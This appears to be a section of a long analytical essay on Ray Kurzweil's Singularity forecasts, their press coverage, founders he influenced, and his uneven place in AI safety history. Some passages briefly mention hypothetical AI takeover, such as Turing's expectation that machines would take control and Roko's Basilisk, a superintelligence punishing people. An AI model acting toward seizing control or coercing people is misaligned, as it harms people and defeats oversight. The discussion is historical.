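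In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If the trend continues, seven more doublings from 16 hours would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. That is close to Kurzweil's date, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its tasks are also mostly in software, and succeeding half the time would not be good enough for most jobs.

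Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test and matching people at every mental task as the same event, because he thought a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to converse convincingly. Language models have made it possible to pass the test without matching people at every task. Kurzweil's wager with Kapor depends only on the test, so a machine could win it for him in 2029 without meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

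## How did Kurzweil shape the public and industry idea of the Singularity?

Kurzweil's books explain at length how he arrived at 2029 and 2045, but the films, magazine stories and news articles that brought those dates to a wider public mostly leave out the explanation. Some people who later founded AI companies read the books, and one of them went back to university afterward.

### The films and the TIME cover

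Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* follows Kurzweil around the world as he explains the forecasts in his 2005 book. It played at the Tribeca Film Festival in April 2009. In February 2011 Ptolemy took it on a tour of five American cities and London, and Kurzweil answered questions after the screenings. Kurzweil also promoted the film on CNN, Fox News, and the comedy shows of Stephen Colbert and Jimmy Kimmel.

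The film gives critics considerable time. The physician William Hurlbut warns of tragedy, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects a war between people who want to build godlike machines and those who want to stop them. Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor who favors merging with machines, thinks humans could still end up subservient to them and living on a farm. Audiences therefore heard about both the merger and the loss of control in one 83-minute film. A second film, based on *The Singularity Is Near*, stressed the date by showing Kurzweil's fictional AI, Ramona, taking a Turing test in 2029.

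The tour opened at the Time-Life Building in New York on 3 February 2011. A week later TIME put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and said on its contents page that humans and machines would soon merge. Lev Grossman's story cited the film. According to Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*, the magazine ran the same cover in its American, European, Asian and South Pacific editions. Big Think called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far in popular media. The closest earlier example was a cover line in *GQ* in December 2009. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* called the story "pretty respectful" toward believers.

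The cover line combined two separate forecasts. Kurzweil based the 2045 date on the falling price of computing, and his forecast about aging has an earlier date. Readers who saw only the cover read that people would stop dying in 2045, the part of his vision that his computing charts support least.

Other outlets then retold the story inconsistently. Big Think defined the Singularity as the time when artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* opened by warning that our species may become obsolete by 2045. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) explained the word by comparison with black holes, where the ordinary rules of physics break down. Within days, one article had led to descriptions of the Singularity as a merger, as machines overtaking us and as a horizon. The inconsistency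 is partly understandable, because Kurzweil mixes all three himself.

Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity* also quotes Grossman defending the forecast as a kind of science, no more science fiction than a weather forecast. The comparison flatters Kurzweil, because weather forecasters can check their predictions daily and learn from the results, while nobody can check a forecast for 2045 until then. In an extract in Press and Appearances' *2045* (2011), Grossman lists Kurzweil's 39 patents, 19 honorary doctorates and National Medal of Technology before turning to his "parallel career as a futurist".

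Doug Wolens's documentary *The Singularity* (2012) featured Kurzweil and two dozen other speakers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Chalmers and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. It played at the 1,400-seat Castro Theatre in San Francisco in September 2013. A reviewer in the Toronto *Globe and Mail* found McKibben, a skeptic, the most compelling speaker. Alex Knapp, the *Forbes* writer who had graded Kurzweil's predictions harshly, liked the film but wanted more criticism of the idea that technology grows exponentially.

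Google hired Kurzweil in 2012, which gave journalists a new credential to mention, and they still exaggerate it. In March 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti called him Google's technical director, a title Russian companies use for a chief technology officer.

### What the press repeated in 2026

A small sample of recent articles from outside the English-speaking world shows which parts of the forecast have lasted. In January, Sputnik Türkiye's *Fütürist Kurzweil’den ‘insanlık tekilliğe 19 yıl içinde ulaşacak’ iddiası* (2026) told Turkish readers that humanity would reach the Singularity within 19 years. Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026) followed in Hungary in February. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), also from Hungary, announced that Kurzweil had made a bold prediction "again", then explained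 that he was standing by one from decades ago. Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026) reached Croatian readers in November, when the newspaper *Glas Slavonije* reprinted his article from the American magazine *Popular Mechanics*. The Romanian agency Mediafax published an undated summary of the same forecasts.

All six give the year 2045. Only RIA Novosti mentions the 86 percent accuracy figure. It attributes the figure to Kurzweil but doesn't say that he did the scoring himself.

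| Source | Language | What readers learn about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik Türkiye | Turkish | A subheading asks whether the change can be controlled, but the paragraph under it is about the 2024 book |
| Origo | Hungarian | The headline has machines taking control of our brains; the text is cheerful about the merger and asks what will happen to jobs |
| RIA Novosti | Russian | People can trust an AI built to reflect them, but the Singularity is also the moment when they lose control of AI |
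| Orf | Croatian | Questions about work and about what it means to be human |
| Mediafax | Romanian | Nanobots that consume living matter, and the rights of digital copies of people |

RIA Novosti attributes both halves of its entry to Kurzweil, but they contradict each other. The first is his familiar argument that AI will hold our values because we made it, which he compares here to raising children. The agency gives no source for the second, which sounds more like Vinge than Kurzweil.

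Mediafax at least describes a disaster, the gray goo scenario that worried Bill Joy in 2000. But the Romanian, Russian and Croatian articles leave out Kurzweil's most important warning, that an AI more intelligent than people would be harder to defend against than nanobots.

The articles agree so well largely because they share a source. Sputnik Türkiye, Origo, Orf and Mediafax all quote the same interview Kurzweil gave to the *Guardian*, and RIA Novosti uses almost the same words without naming the newspaper. Sputnik Türkiye and Origo also repeat a remark about our "hybrid future" that the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy made to *Popular Mechanics*.

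Orf, Sputnik Türkiye and Origo all repeat a mistake about Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI, writing that he expected it once machines could do a trillion calculations per second. His 1999 estimate for the brain was 20,000 times higher. IBM's Roadrunner could already do a thousand trillion calculations per second in 2009, so on this version of the theory human-level AI would be long overdue. The mistake also obscures his argument for 2029, which was about when researchers would have the software.

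Origo and Sputnik Türkiye say that the word "singularity" comes from quantum physics, but it comes from mathematics and the study of black holes. None of the articles claims that Kurzweil coined it, but the Russian, Croatian and Romanian ones never mention Vinge or Good, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole idea is his. Quiggin, writing for readers who follow economics, correctly traces the idea from Ulam and von Neumann to Vinge and then Kurzweil. He also says Kurzweil's 2005 book anticipated nearly all the claims economists are now debating about AI and growth.

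Some of the writers express doubt. Origo and Orf both compare the forecast to the flying cars in *Back to the Future Part II*, and Mediafax notes that these are only predictions. Yet Orf ends by saying that no evidence currently points against the forecast, and Origo ends by saying that nothing seems able to stop the change.

### Which founders credit him

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, told TIME in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer. He came away thinking there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and took this seriously enough to return to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland, where he wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

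Legg has kept the number but now defines the target more carefully. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which could also compose symphonies and devise new scientific theories, three to six years later, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Kurzweil's 2029 date is for something closer to full AGI, so although Legg's 2028 date is earlier, his comparable forecast is probably a few years later.

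Legg did not adopt Kurzweil's view of the danger. Kurzweil had little faith in technical safeguards, while Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. In 2023 Legg gave a 70 percent chance that he and others would solve the safety problem by 2028. If that estimate is independent of his 50 percent estimate for human-level AI by 2028, the two imply about a 15 percent chance that such AI will exist by then with the problem still unsolved. Legg also used to ask job applicants how they felt about the risks of AGI, to see how they reacted to an idea that many people found "completely bonkers".

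The evidence about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is weaker because it comes from his sister. Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that she remembers him first becoming interested in AI in college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. This is just possible, since the book came out in September 2005 and he graduated in 2006.

Amodei himself gives other reasons for moving from physics to AI. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he had long wanted to know how intelligence works and had planned to study the brain. By the time he finished his doctorate, AI was starting to work, and building parts of an intelligence looked like a better way to understand it than studying "the messiness of the brain". In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he adds a personal reason. His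 father died in 2006 of an illness that became curable in most cases within four years. Amodei turned to biology, found its problems too complicated for human researchers, and decided that AI was the only technology that could help.

These accounts are compatible, since a book can interest a student in AI years before he has a practical reason to work on it. But if the sister's memory is right, Kurzweil's book explains how Amodei's interest began and little about what followed. Amodei even departed from Kurzweil's preferred route to AI by giving up on studying the brain and working directly on machines.

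Amodei shares many of Kurzweil's hopes. He told Wiblin that AI might eventually give people such control over biology that it "could make us whoever and whatever we want to be". In a 2024 essay he predicted that AI would help double the human lifespan. He also talks about exponential growth much as Kurzweil does, saying that a curve seems to be just starting two years before it "goes totally crazy". But he says he learned to trust such curves at the Chinese company Baidu, where he saw speech recognition improve smoothly as his team added data and computing power. He could have drawn that conclusion from the data without Kurzweil's influence.

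Kurzweil's influence is harder to establish for Sam Altman and for Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI. Fisher and Severini argue that both owe a debt to Singularitarian thinking. They cite Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which describes technological progress as exponential and the coming change as unstoppable. They also cite Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023), where he keeps his distance from the Singularity movement but still treats exponential growth as beyond doubt. These ideas do resemble Kurzweil's, but Moore's law was a common idea in Silicon Valley decades before Altman's essay. Fisher and Severini infer influence from shared ideas, and neither man credits Kurzweil in the passages they quote.

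### The belief that it is inevitable

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and distinguish those who are certain it will from those who think it likely. Vinge was already certain in 1983, when he wrote that the process leading to the Singularity could not yet be predicted and that this did not matter. Kurzweil proposed a process, his law of accelerating returns, which Fisher and Severini consider the most ambitious and influential defense of the view that this transformation is certain.

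Fisher and Severini use Nick Bostrom as their example of the more cautious group. In 2009 he named two conditions for a "posthuman" future: technology must keep advancing, and superintelligence must be possible. He thought both were probably true but not guaranteed. In *Superintelligence* he set Kurzweil's curves aside and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that Kurzweil's ideas still influenced the results unnoticed, because people who already believed in AGI were more likely to answer. In the more recent survey only 31 percent replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. The bias is likely, though the surveys can't show whether it came from reading Kurzweil.

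Newspapers can easily present a likely outcome as certain. In the Croatian text, Orf writes that other philosophers and AI experts, including Bostrom, agree that some form of merger is "probably inevitable". Sputnik Türkiye's version of the sentence omits "probably".

Fisher and Severini argue that to be certain, someone must be sure that machines can be truly intelligent, that people can recognize that intelligence, that history will keep following its old pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who was 80 percent confident of each condition, and thought them independent, should be only about 41 percent confident of all four. That figure is a little too low, because AGI could arrive without exponential growth in technology as a whole, but dropping that condition raises it only to about 51 percent.

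Some of Kurzweil's critics have also made forecasts that turned out wrong. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth follows S-curves, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. In the United States it is now around 92 percent. Modis had presented the figure as a rough illustration, but the error is a reminder that S-curve forecasts also rest on an assumption about how growth will continue.

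Economic research gives a better reason to doubt that growth will continue by itself. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, may be halving about every 13 years. Kurzweil thinks the overall rate of progress doubles every ten. Both can be true only if total research effort doubles roughly every five and a half years. That could happen, especially if AI systems do more of the research, but somebody would have to pay for it.

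Vinge added competition to his argument in 1993, saying that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini think the belief that AGI is inevitable intensifies this competition in companies and governments. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A forecast of AGI can help bring it about by persuading investors to pay for the computers needed to build it.

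A weakness in their argument is that companies would race to build something very profitable even if they thought it was only possible, so certainty isn't needed to explain the race. But certainty does weaken the case for holding back, because a company that expects AGI to arrive anyway can tell itself that stopping would change only who gets there first. Kurzweil used a version of this reasoning against the proposed pause in 2023.

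Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Big Technology that the strangest thing about the company's early days was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". He explained that the founders had measured how language models improved with size and could see that bigger ones would be good. Their evidence was much more directly related to what they were predicting than Kurzweil's law of history was to his forecasts, so it deserved more confidence. Companies face the same commercial pressure whichever kind of evidence they rely on. Amodei conceded to Bloomberg Businessweek that "You can't really fight the market head-on", and he hopes instead to win customers in a way that pushes competitors to become safer.

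### Is it a religion?

Fisher and Severini list six works that accuse Kurzweil of preaching a religion. The earliest ran in the *Boston Globe* in February 2005, seven months before his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out. A 2012 chapter by Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors is titled "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that it depends on faith. Megan O'Gieblyn (2021) found strong echoes of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was leading toward union with God, and thinks the Singularity movement may have a direct historical link to him.

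The comparison is understandable because Kurzweil offers a way to survive death and a date when human life will be transformed. He wrote in 2005 that the spread of order through the universe is the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change. Some of the movement's followers have gone further than he has. In a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, an otherwise kind superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Commentators have compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet.

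Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil as "routinely coy" about the comparison with religion. In *Transcendent Man*, he answers the question of whether God exists with "Not yet", which is a weak defense because it accepts the comparison and moves God into the future. His published scorecard of his predictions for 2009 and his wager with Mitch Kapor are a better defense, because prophets seldom agree in advance on what would prove them wrong.

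Resembling religion also doesn't make a forecast wrong. People who find Kurzweil's talk of destiny embarrassing now give dates for AGI close to his, based on tests of working systems. The charge of resembling religion is much stronger against his claims about the universe's purpose, for which he has no comparable evidence, since trends in computer prices don't bear on that question.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) make a more political accusation. In Fisher and Severini's summary, they argue that this kind of techno-optimism owes less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and to a new form of eugenics. The charge of authoritarianism fits Kurzweil badly, since he wants access to AI spread widely and has warned against totalitarian governments. The charge of eugenics is harder for him to dismiss, because he expects a future divided between enhanced and unenhanced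 people, in which the enhanced have nearly all the intelligence.

Fisher and Severini think the industry still has the same problem after dropping Kurzweil's language. Suleyman claims no purpose for the universe, but in their reading he treats technology as following its own fate whatever people decide. They conclude that anyone who is certain about AGI is relying on a sort of faith in technology. That is fair to people who really are certain, but not to someone like Legg, who has put the odds at 50 percent for more than twenty years.

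## Does Kurzweil belong to mainstream science or to the fringe in the history of AI safety?

People begin the history of AI safety either with the founders of computer science, who worried about thinking machines before anyone could build one, or with transhumanists on internet mailing lists around 2000. Kurzweil fits neither version well, because he had national honors and a post at Google but also hoped to outlive his body.

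### Computer scientists or transhumanists?

In a talk from about 1951, Alan Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't easily stop should be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Good described the intelligence explosion five years later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised the same worry in the 2010s and often quotes Wiener. On this account, AI safety is an old question in computer science that most researchers ignored.

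Turing, Wiener and Good raised the question, but none of them founded a field to answer it. Burden and colleagues describe nearly all thinking about it before 2000 as extremely speculative. They date the start of formal work to the following decade, and their account of it focuses mainly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who both came from transhumanist circles. Yudkowsky posted his early plans for the Singularity to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s, where he met the entrepreneur Brian Atkins. In July 2000 they and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association two years earlier.

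The mainstream and fringe histories of AI safety overlap, since computer scientists had the idea first and transhumanists supplied many of the people who first worked on it full time. In 2012, Yudkowsky's institute gave a $1,000 safety research prize named after Turing to Bill Hibbard, the reviewer who had criticized Kurzweil's book for its thin treatment of AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Russell's textbook first mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in its third edition, in December 2009.

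Kurzweil belongs to neither mainstream science nor the fringe in the history of AI safety. Burden and colleagues give him a few sentences among the early speculators. They describe him as optimistic about people's "ability to control human-level AI", which is wrong, since he wrote in 2005 that no purely technical strategy would work. But they have good reason to leave him out of the later history, because he published no technical research on safety.

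Kurzweil's honors don't settle the question, because he received them for machines that read print and play music. A profile in Fortune pointed out that he had 13 honorary doctorates but "no real one". His job at Google is weak evidence too, because while he was there the company also employed Geoffrey Hinton, who left in 2023 to warn about AI, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks such warnings distract from the harm AI already does.

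Kurzweil's transhumanist ties are also easy to document. LittleSis, a database of connections among influential people, lists him as a member of the Extropy Institute and of Alcor, a cryonics organization. When he joined the board of advisors of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, he said it had long advised him on the social effects of technology.

Odd beliefs alone don't make someone a fringe figure. Turing called the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming in the 1950 paper that introduced his test, but his argument about machines didn't depend on telepathy. Kurzweil's reassurance about AI does depend on people merging with it. A scientist who rejects the merger can still use everything Turing wrote about machines taking control, but has to give up most of Kurzweil's answer to that problem.

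### His part in the Singularity Institute

The evidence that Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute in 2004 is thin. Encyclopedia General (2005), a blog that reprinted an encyclopedia article, reported that he and Bostrom joined the institute's advisory board in 2004. LittleSis lists a position for him there but gives no date. Timelines Wiki's detailed chronology records two staff appointments in 2004 and Peter Thiel's arrival as an adviser in February 2006, but its entries for 2004 don't mention Kurzweil.

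The institute was certainly working with him by the following year. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), had quoted him in May 2004, in an issue that also publicized a transhumanist conference. In August 2005, the institute's announcement *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* offered a signed advance copy of his book to anyone who donated $200 or more. It described the offer as made "in partnership with Ray Kurzweil" and praised his 20-year record of accurate predictions.

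The partnership made more sense then than it would now. Until 2006 the institute's stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its founders wanted to build the technology they worried about. Like Kurzweil, they expected a wonderful future if it went well.

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006, with free admission. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) advertised Kurzweil as the keynote speaker in a hall with about 1,800 seats. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* places him first after the introduction. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by an attendee, indirectly confirms this by naming Douglas Hofstadter as the second speaker.

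Kurzweil's talk was titled "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours or days, and in a soft one this takes years. Kurzweil has consistently expected gradual progress. Researchers who fear a hard takeoff worry more than he does, because it would leave no time to correct a mistake. Bostrom spoke third, on AI and existential risk.

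Later accounts probably overstate Kurzweil's role as an organizer. When Singularity University bought the conference in 2012, it named him and Thiel as the conference's founders, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* adds the institute itself. But Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute in 2006, said in an email at the time that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was organizing the event. The email is quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on a life-extension website. Kurzweil's website, the institute and the Stanford Transhumanist Association were co-sponsors. Emerson's version deserves more trust because he wrote it before anyone had a commercial interest in the conference's brand.

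Three days before the Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and Regulation of AI* that none of the speakers would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested the sociologist James Hughes. Hughes spoke at the next Summit and also joined Yudkowsky and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute in a public dialogue with Kurzweil.

Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits the institute ran, while MIRI's lists include Yudkowsky for only five. The titles of their talks show how differently they and their colleagues used the events.

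| Summit | Kurzweil's subject | A talk on AI safety that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hard or soft takeoff | Bostrom on AI and existential risks |
| 2007 | A dialogue with three other speakers | Yudkowsky on the challenge of Friendly AI |
| 2008 | Exponential progress in information technology | None, judging by the titles |
| 2009 | Exponential growth; critics of the Singularity | Anna Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion |
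| 2010 | The mind and how to build one | The roboticist David Hanson on characters and Friendly AI |
| 2011 | From early chatbots to passing the Turing test | Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI |
| 2012 | How to create a mind | Luke Muehlhauser on the Singularity's promise and peril |

None of Kurzweil's talk titles after 2006 suggests that safety was his main subject, though titles are only a rough guide and he may have discussed danger in any of these talks.

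### Who kept the word "Singularity"

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. The sale included the Singularity Institute's brand and its web address, singularity.org. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a post dated 30 January (MIRI, 2013). Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012, when the institute agreed to it.

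The institute's official reason for changing its name was to avoid confusion, but its market research gave it another. Researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute deliberately chose a vague name, and pointed out that university departments and independent research organizations had long preferred such names.

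The sale also paid for a change of direction. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement and would now spend much more of its money on research. It set aside most of the proceeds for a "Friendly AI team". Because the buyer of the word "Singularity" and the conference was a company Kurzweil had co-founded, that company's money went toward the technical research he had expected to fail.

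The institute had tried out that kind of research in November, when four people spent a week in Berkeley working on a mathematical problem in Friendly AI. One of them, Paul Christiano, later founded the Alignment Research Center, the source of the one alignment method Kurzweil named in 2024.

Kurzweil and MIRI, once partners, now disagree much more. In 2024 MIRI called for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understand it far better. Kurzweil had opposed a six-month pause in 2023.

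### How researchers drew away from him

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote about threats to civilization in *Our Final Century* (2003). Burden and colleagues quote him placing Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of what he called the visionary fringe. Rees also compared belief in a coming Singularity to some Christians' belief in the Rapture, when they expect God to take believers up to heaven.

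In 2012 Rees helped found a center at Cambridge to study existential risks, including those from AI. One of his co-founders, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had spoken at the Summit in 2011 and spoke there again in October 2012. Rees thus took the danger seriously and worked with people from the Summit without accepting Kurzweil's forecast.

Bostrom had more to distance himself from, since he had advised the same institute and spoken on the same stage. Near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), he replaces the word "singularity" with "intelligence explosion", because people had used "singularity" in too many senses and it had taken on an almost religious air of technological utopia.

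Bostrom had avoided the word "singularity", but two years later Walsh wrote that he "has predicted a technological singularity". The description is fair, since Walsh defines the singularity as a machine redesigning itself and quickly far surpassing people. But it put Bostrom back under the same label as Kurzweil.

Walsh also thought the label was a problem because the Singularity had become associated with "somewhat challenging ideas like life extension and transhumanism", which distracted people from whether machines could improve their own intelligence exponentially. He observed that most of the debate took place outside mainstream AI research, perhaps because many proponents came from outside it.

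A small example from the Summits supports him. *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), a transcript published by the transhumanist-leaning institute IEET, introduces Bostrom's 2006 talk as one on "Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity". Bostrom begins by giving a different title, on existential risks and AI, and then defines risk by how many people it affects and how badly. A reader who saw only the introduction would have expected a talk about living longer.

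### One family?

Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) reject the distinction these researchers were drawing. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, effective altruists try to do the most good with their time and money, and longtermists give priority to people who may live in the distant future. These movements include both Kurzweil and most early AI safety researchers.

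Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and the hope of a superior posthuman future, a hope they trace to 20th-century eugenics. In their view, people who race to build AGI and people who warn that it could kill everyone are part of the same project, because both treat AGI as the most important thing in history. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

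The history of the Summit supports much of what they say about shared membership. The Singularity Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. *The Transhumanists*, a 2009 Forbes article on that year's Summit, put Kurzweil, Thiel, Chalmers and the anti-aging researcher Aubrey de Grey under one label. Their claim that warning and building go together also has some support. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, the same year they founded DeepMind, and Thiel became one of the company's first investors.

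In 2023, Hughes, whom Hibbard had wanted at the first Summit, and Eli Sennesh responded to an earlier version of the argument. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored left-wing transhumanists like Hughes. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the acronym lumps together groups that disagree about important matters.

Kurzweil and MIRI are a good test of that objection. They shared a stage, donors and a vocabulary for years, yet he wants to merge with AI and MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building it. A theory that treats this as a disagreement within one movement may describe their past well, but it would be a poor guide to which policies they support.

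The grouping also fits the field less well over time. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote before any of these movements took their present form, and Hinton and Russell came to the subject through computer science. Even if every safety researcher had come from the Extropians' mailing list, that would be a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but it would not show that they are wrong. Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they ask who gained influence and money from these ideas than when they criticize the ideas for their origins.

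### Did he help or hurt the subject?

Kurzweil drew crowds. Fortune reported that he charged $25,000 for a speech and had given 40 in one year, which comes to $1 million. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the host of the 2009 Summit introduced him as the reason everyone was there, and its reporter saw some truth in this. More than 800 people came, and a weekend ticket cost $498, so 800 full-price tickets would have brought the institute about $400,000 before costs. In a talk announcement that the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA sent around in December 2012, the institute put its usual attendance at about 1,000 and listed coverage in TIME, *Wired* and the *New York Times*.

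These figures show that the Singularity had an audience, but it is harder to show that this audience went on to work on safety. Legg is the clearest case, since Kurzweil's 1999 book helped send him back to university. In its newsletter, the institute credited the Summit, LessWrong and other programs with building a community large enough to hire researchers from, but LessWrong was Yudkowsky's project. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Nobody seems to have collected similar figures for Kurzweil's books.

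The best evidence that Kurzweil made the subject easier to dismiss comes from *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016). Amnon Eden had organized conference sessions on the Singularity in 2009 and 2010 and co-edited a book of essays in which critics replied to each contribution. He concluded that people were using "Singularity" for two opposite scenarios, a threat to human existence from superintelligent machines and Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines. He wrote that this ambiguity had caused "endless confusion" and helped to undermine the legitimacy of the debate.

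Eden's examples of the confusion include the *Guardian*'s 2014 interview with Kurzweil about his work at Google. But he also blames films such as *Terminator*, for which Kurzweil is not responsible. They taught the public to picture malevolent robots, whereas careful writers worry about machines that are indifferent to people. The institute had also chosen the word "Singularity" for its name in 2000, five years before Kurzweil's best-known book on the subject, though his success then changed what most people understood by it.

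The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a poor test of whether avoiding the word "Singularity" made people take the subject more seriously. Bostrom dropped the word, and Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. But neural networks had begun to improve dramatically in 2012, which gave the public a new reason to listen whatever he called his subject. Gates had also praised Kurzweil, so the association with Kurzweil had evidently not put him off.

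The "Singularity" label may have put off some recruits, as the institute's market research suggests, but some mainstream researchers engaged with the subject while Kurzweil was still its most famous face. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author and a senior researcher at Google, spoke at the Summits of 2007 and 2012, and their textbook discussed Friendly AI before the institute changed its name. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, spoke in 2007.

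The evidence that Kurzweil reached an audience is therefore stronger than the evidence that he did damage, though neither shows what would have happened without him. In 2005, Hibbard called him "the primary educator on intelligence technology" and asked him to tell the public how unequal a society with unregulated AI could become, so that people could decide whether they wanted such a society.
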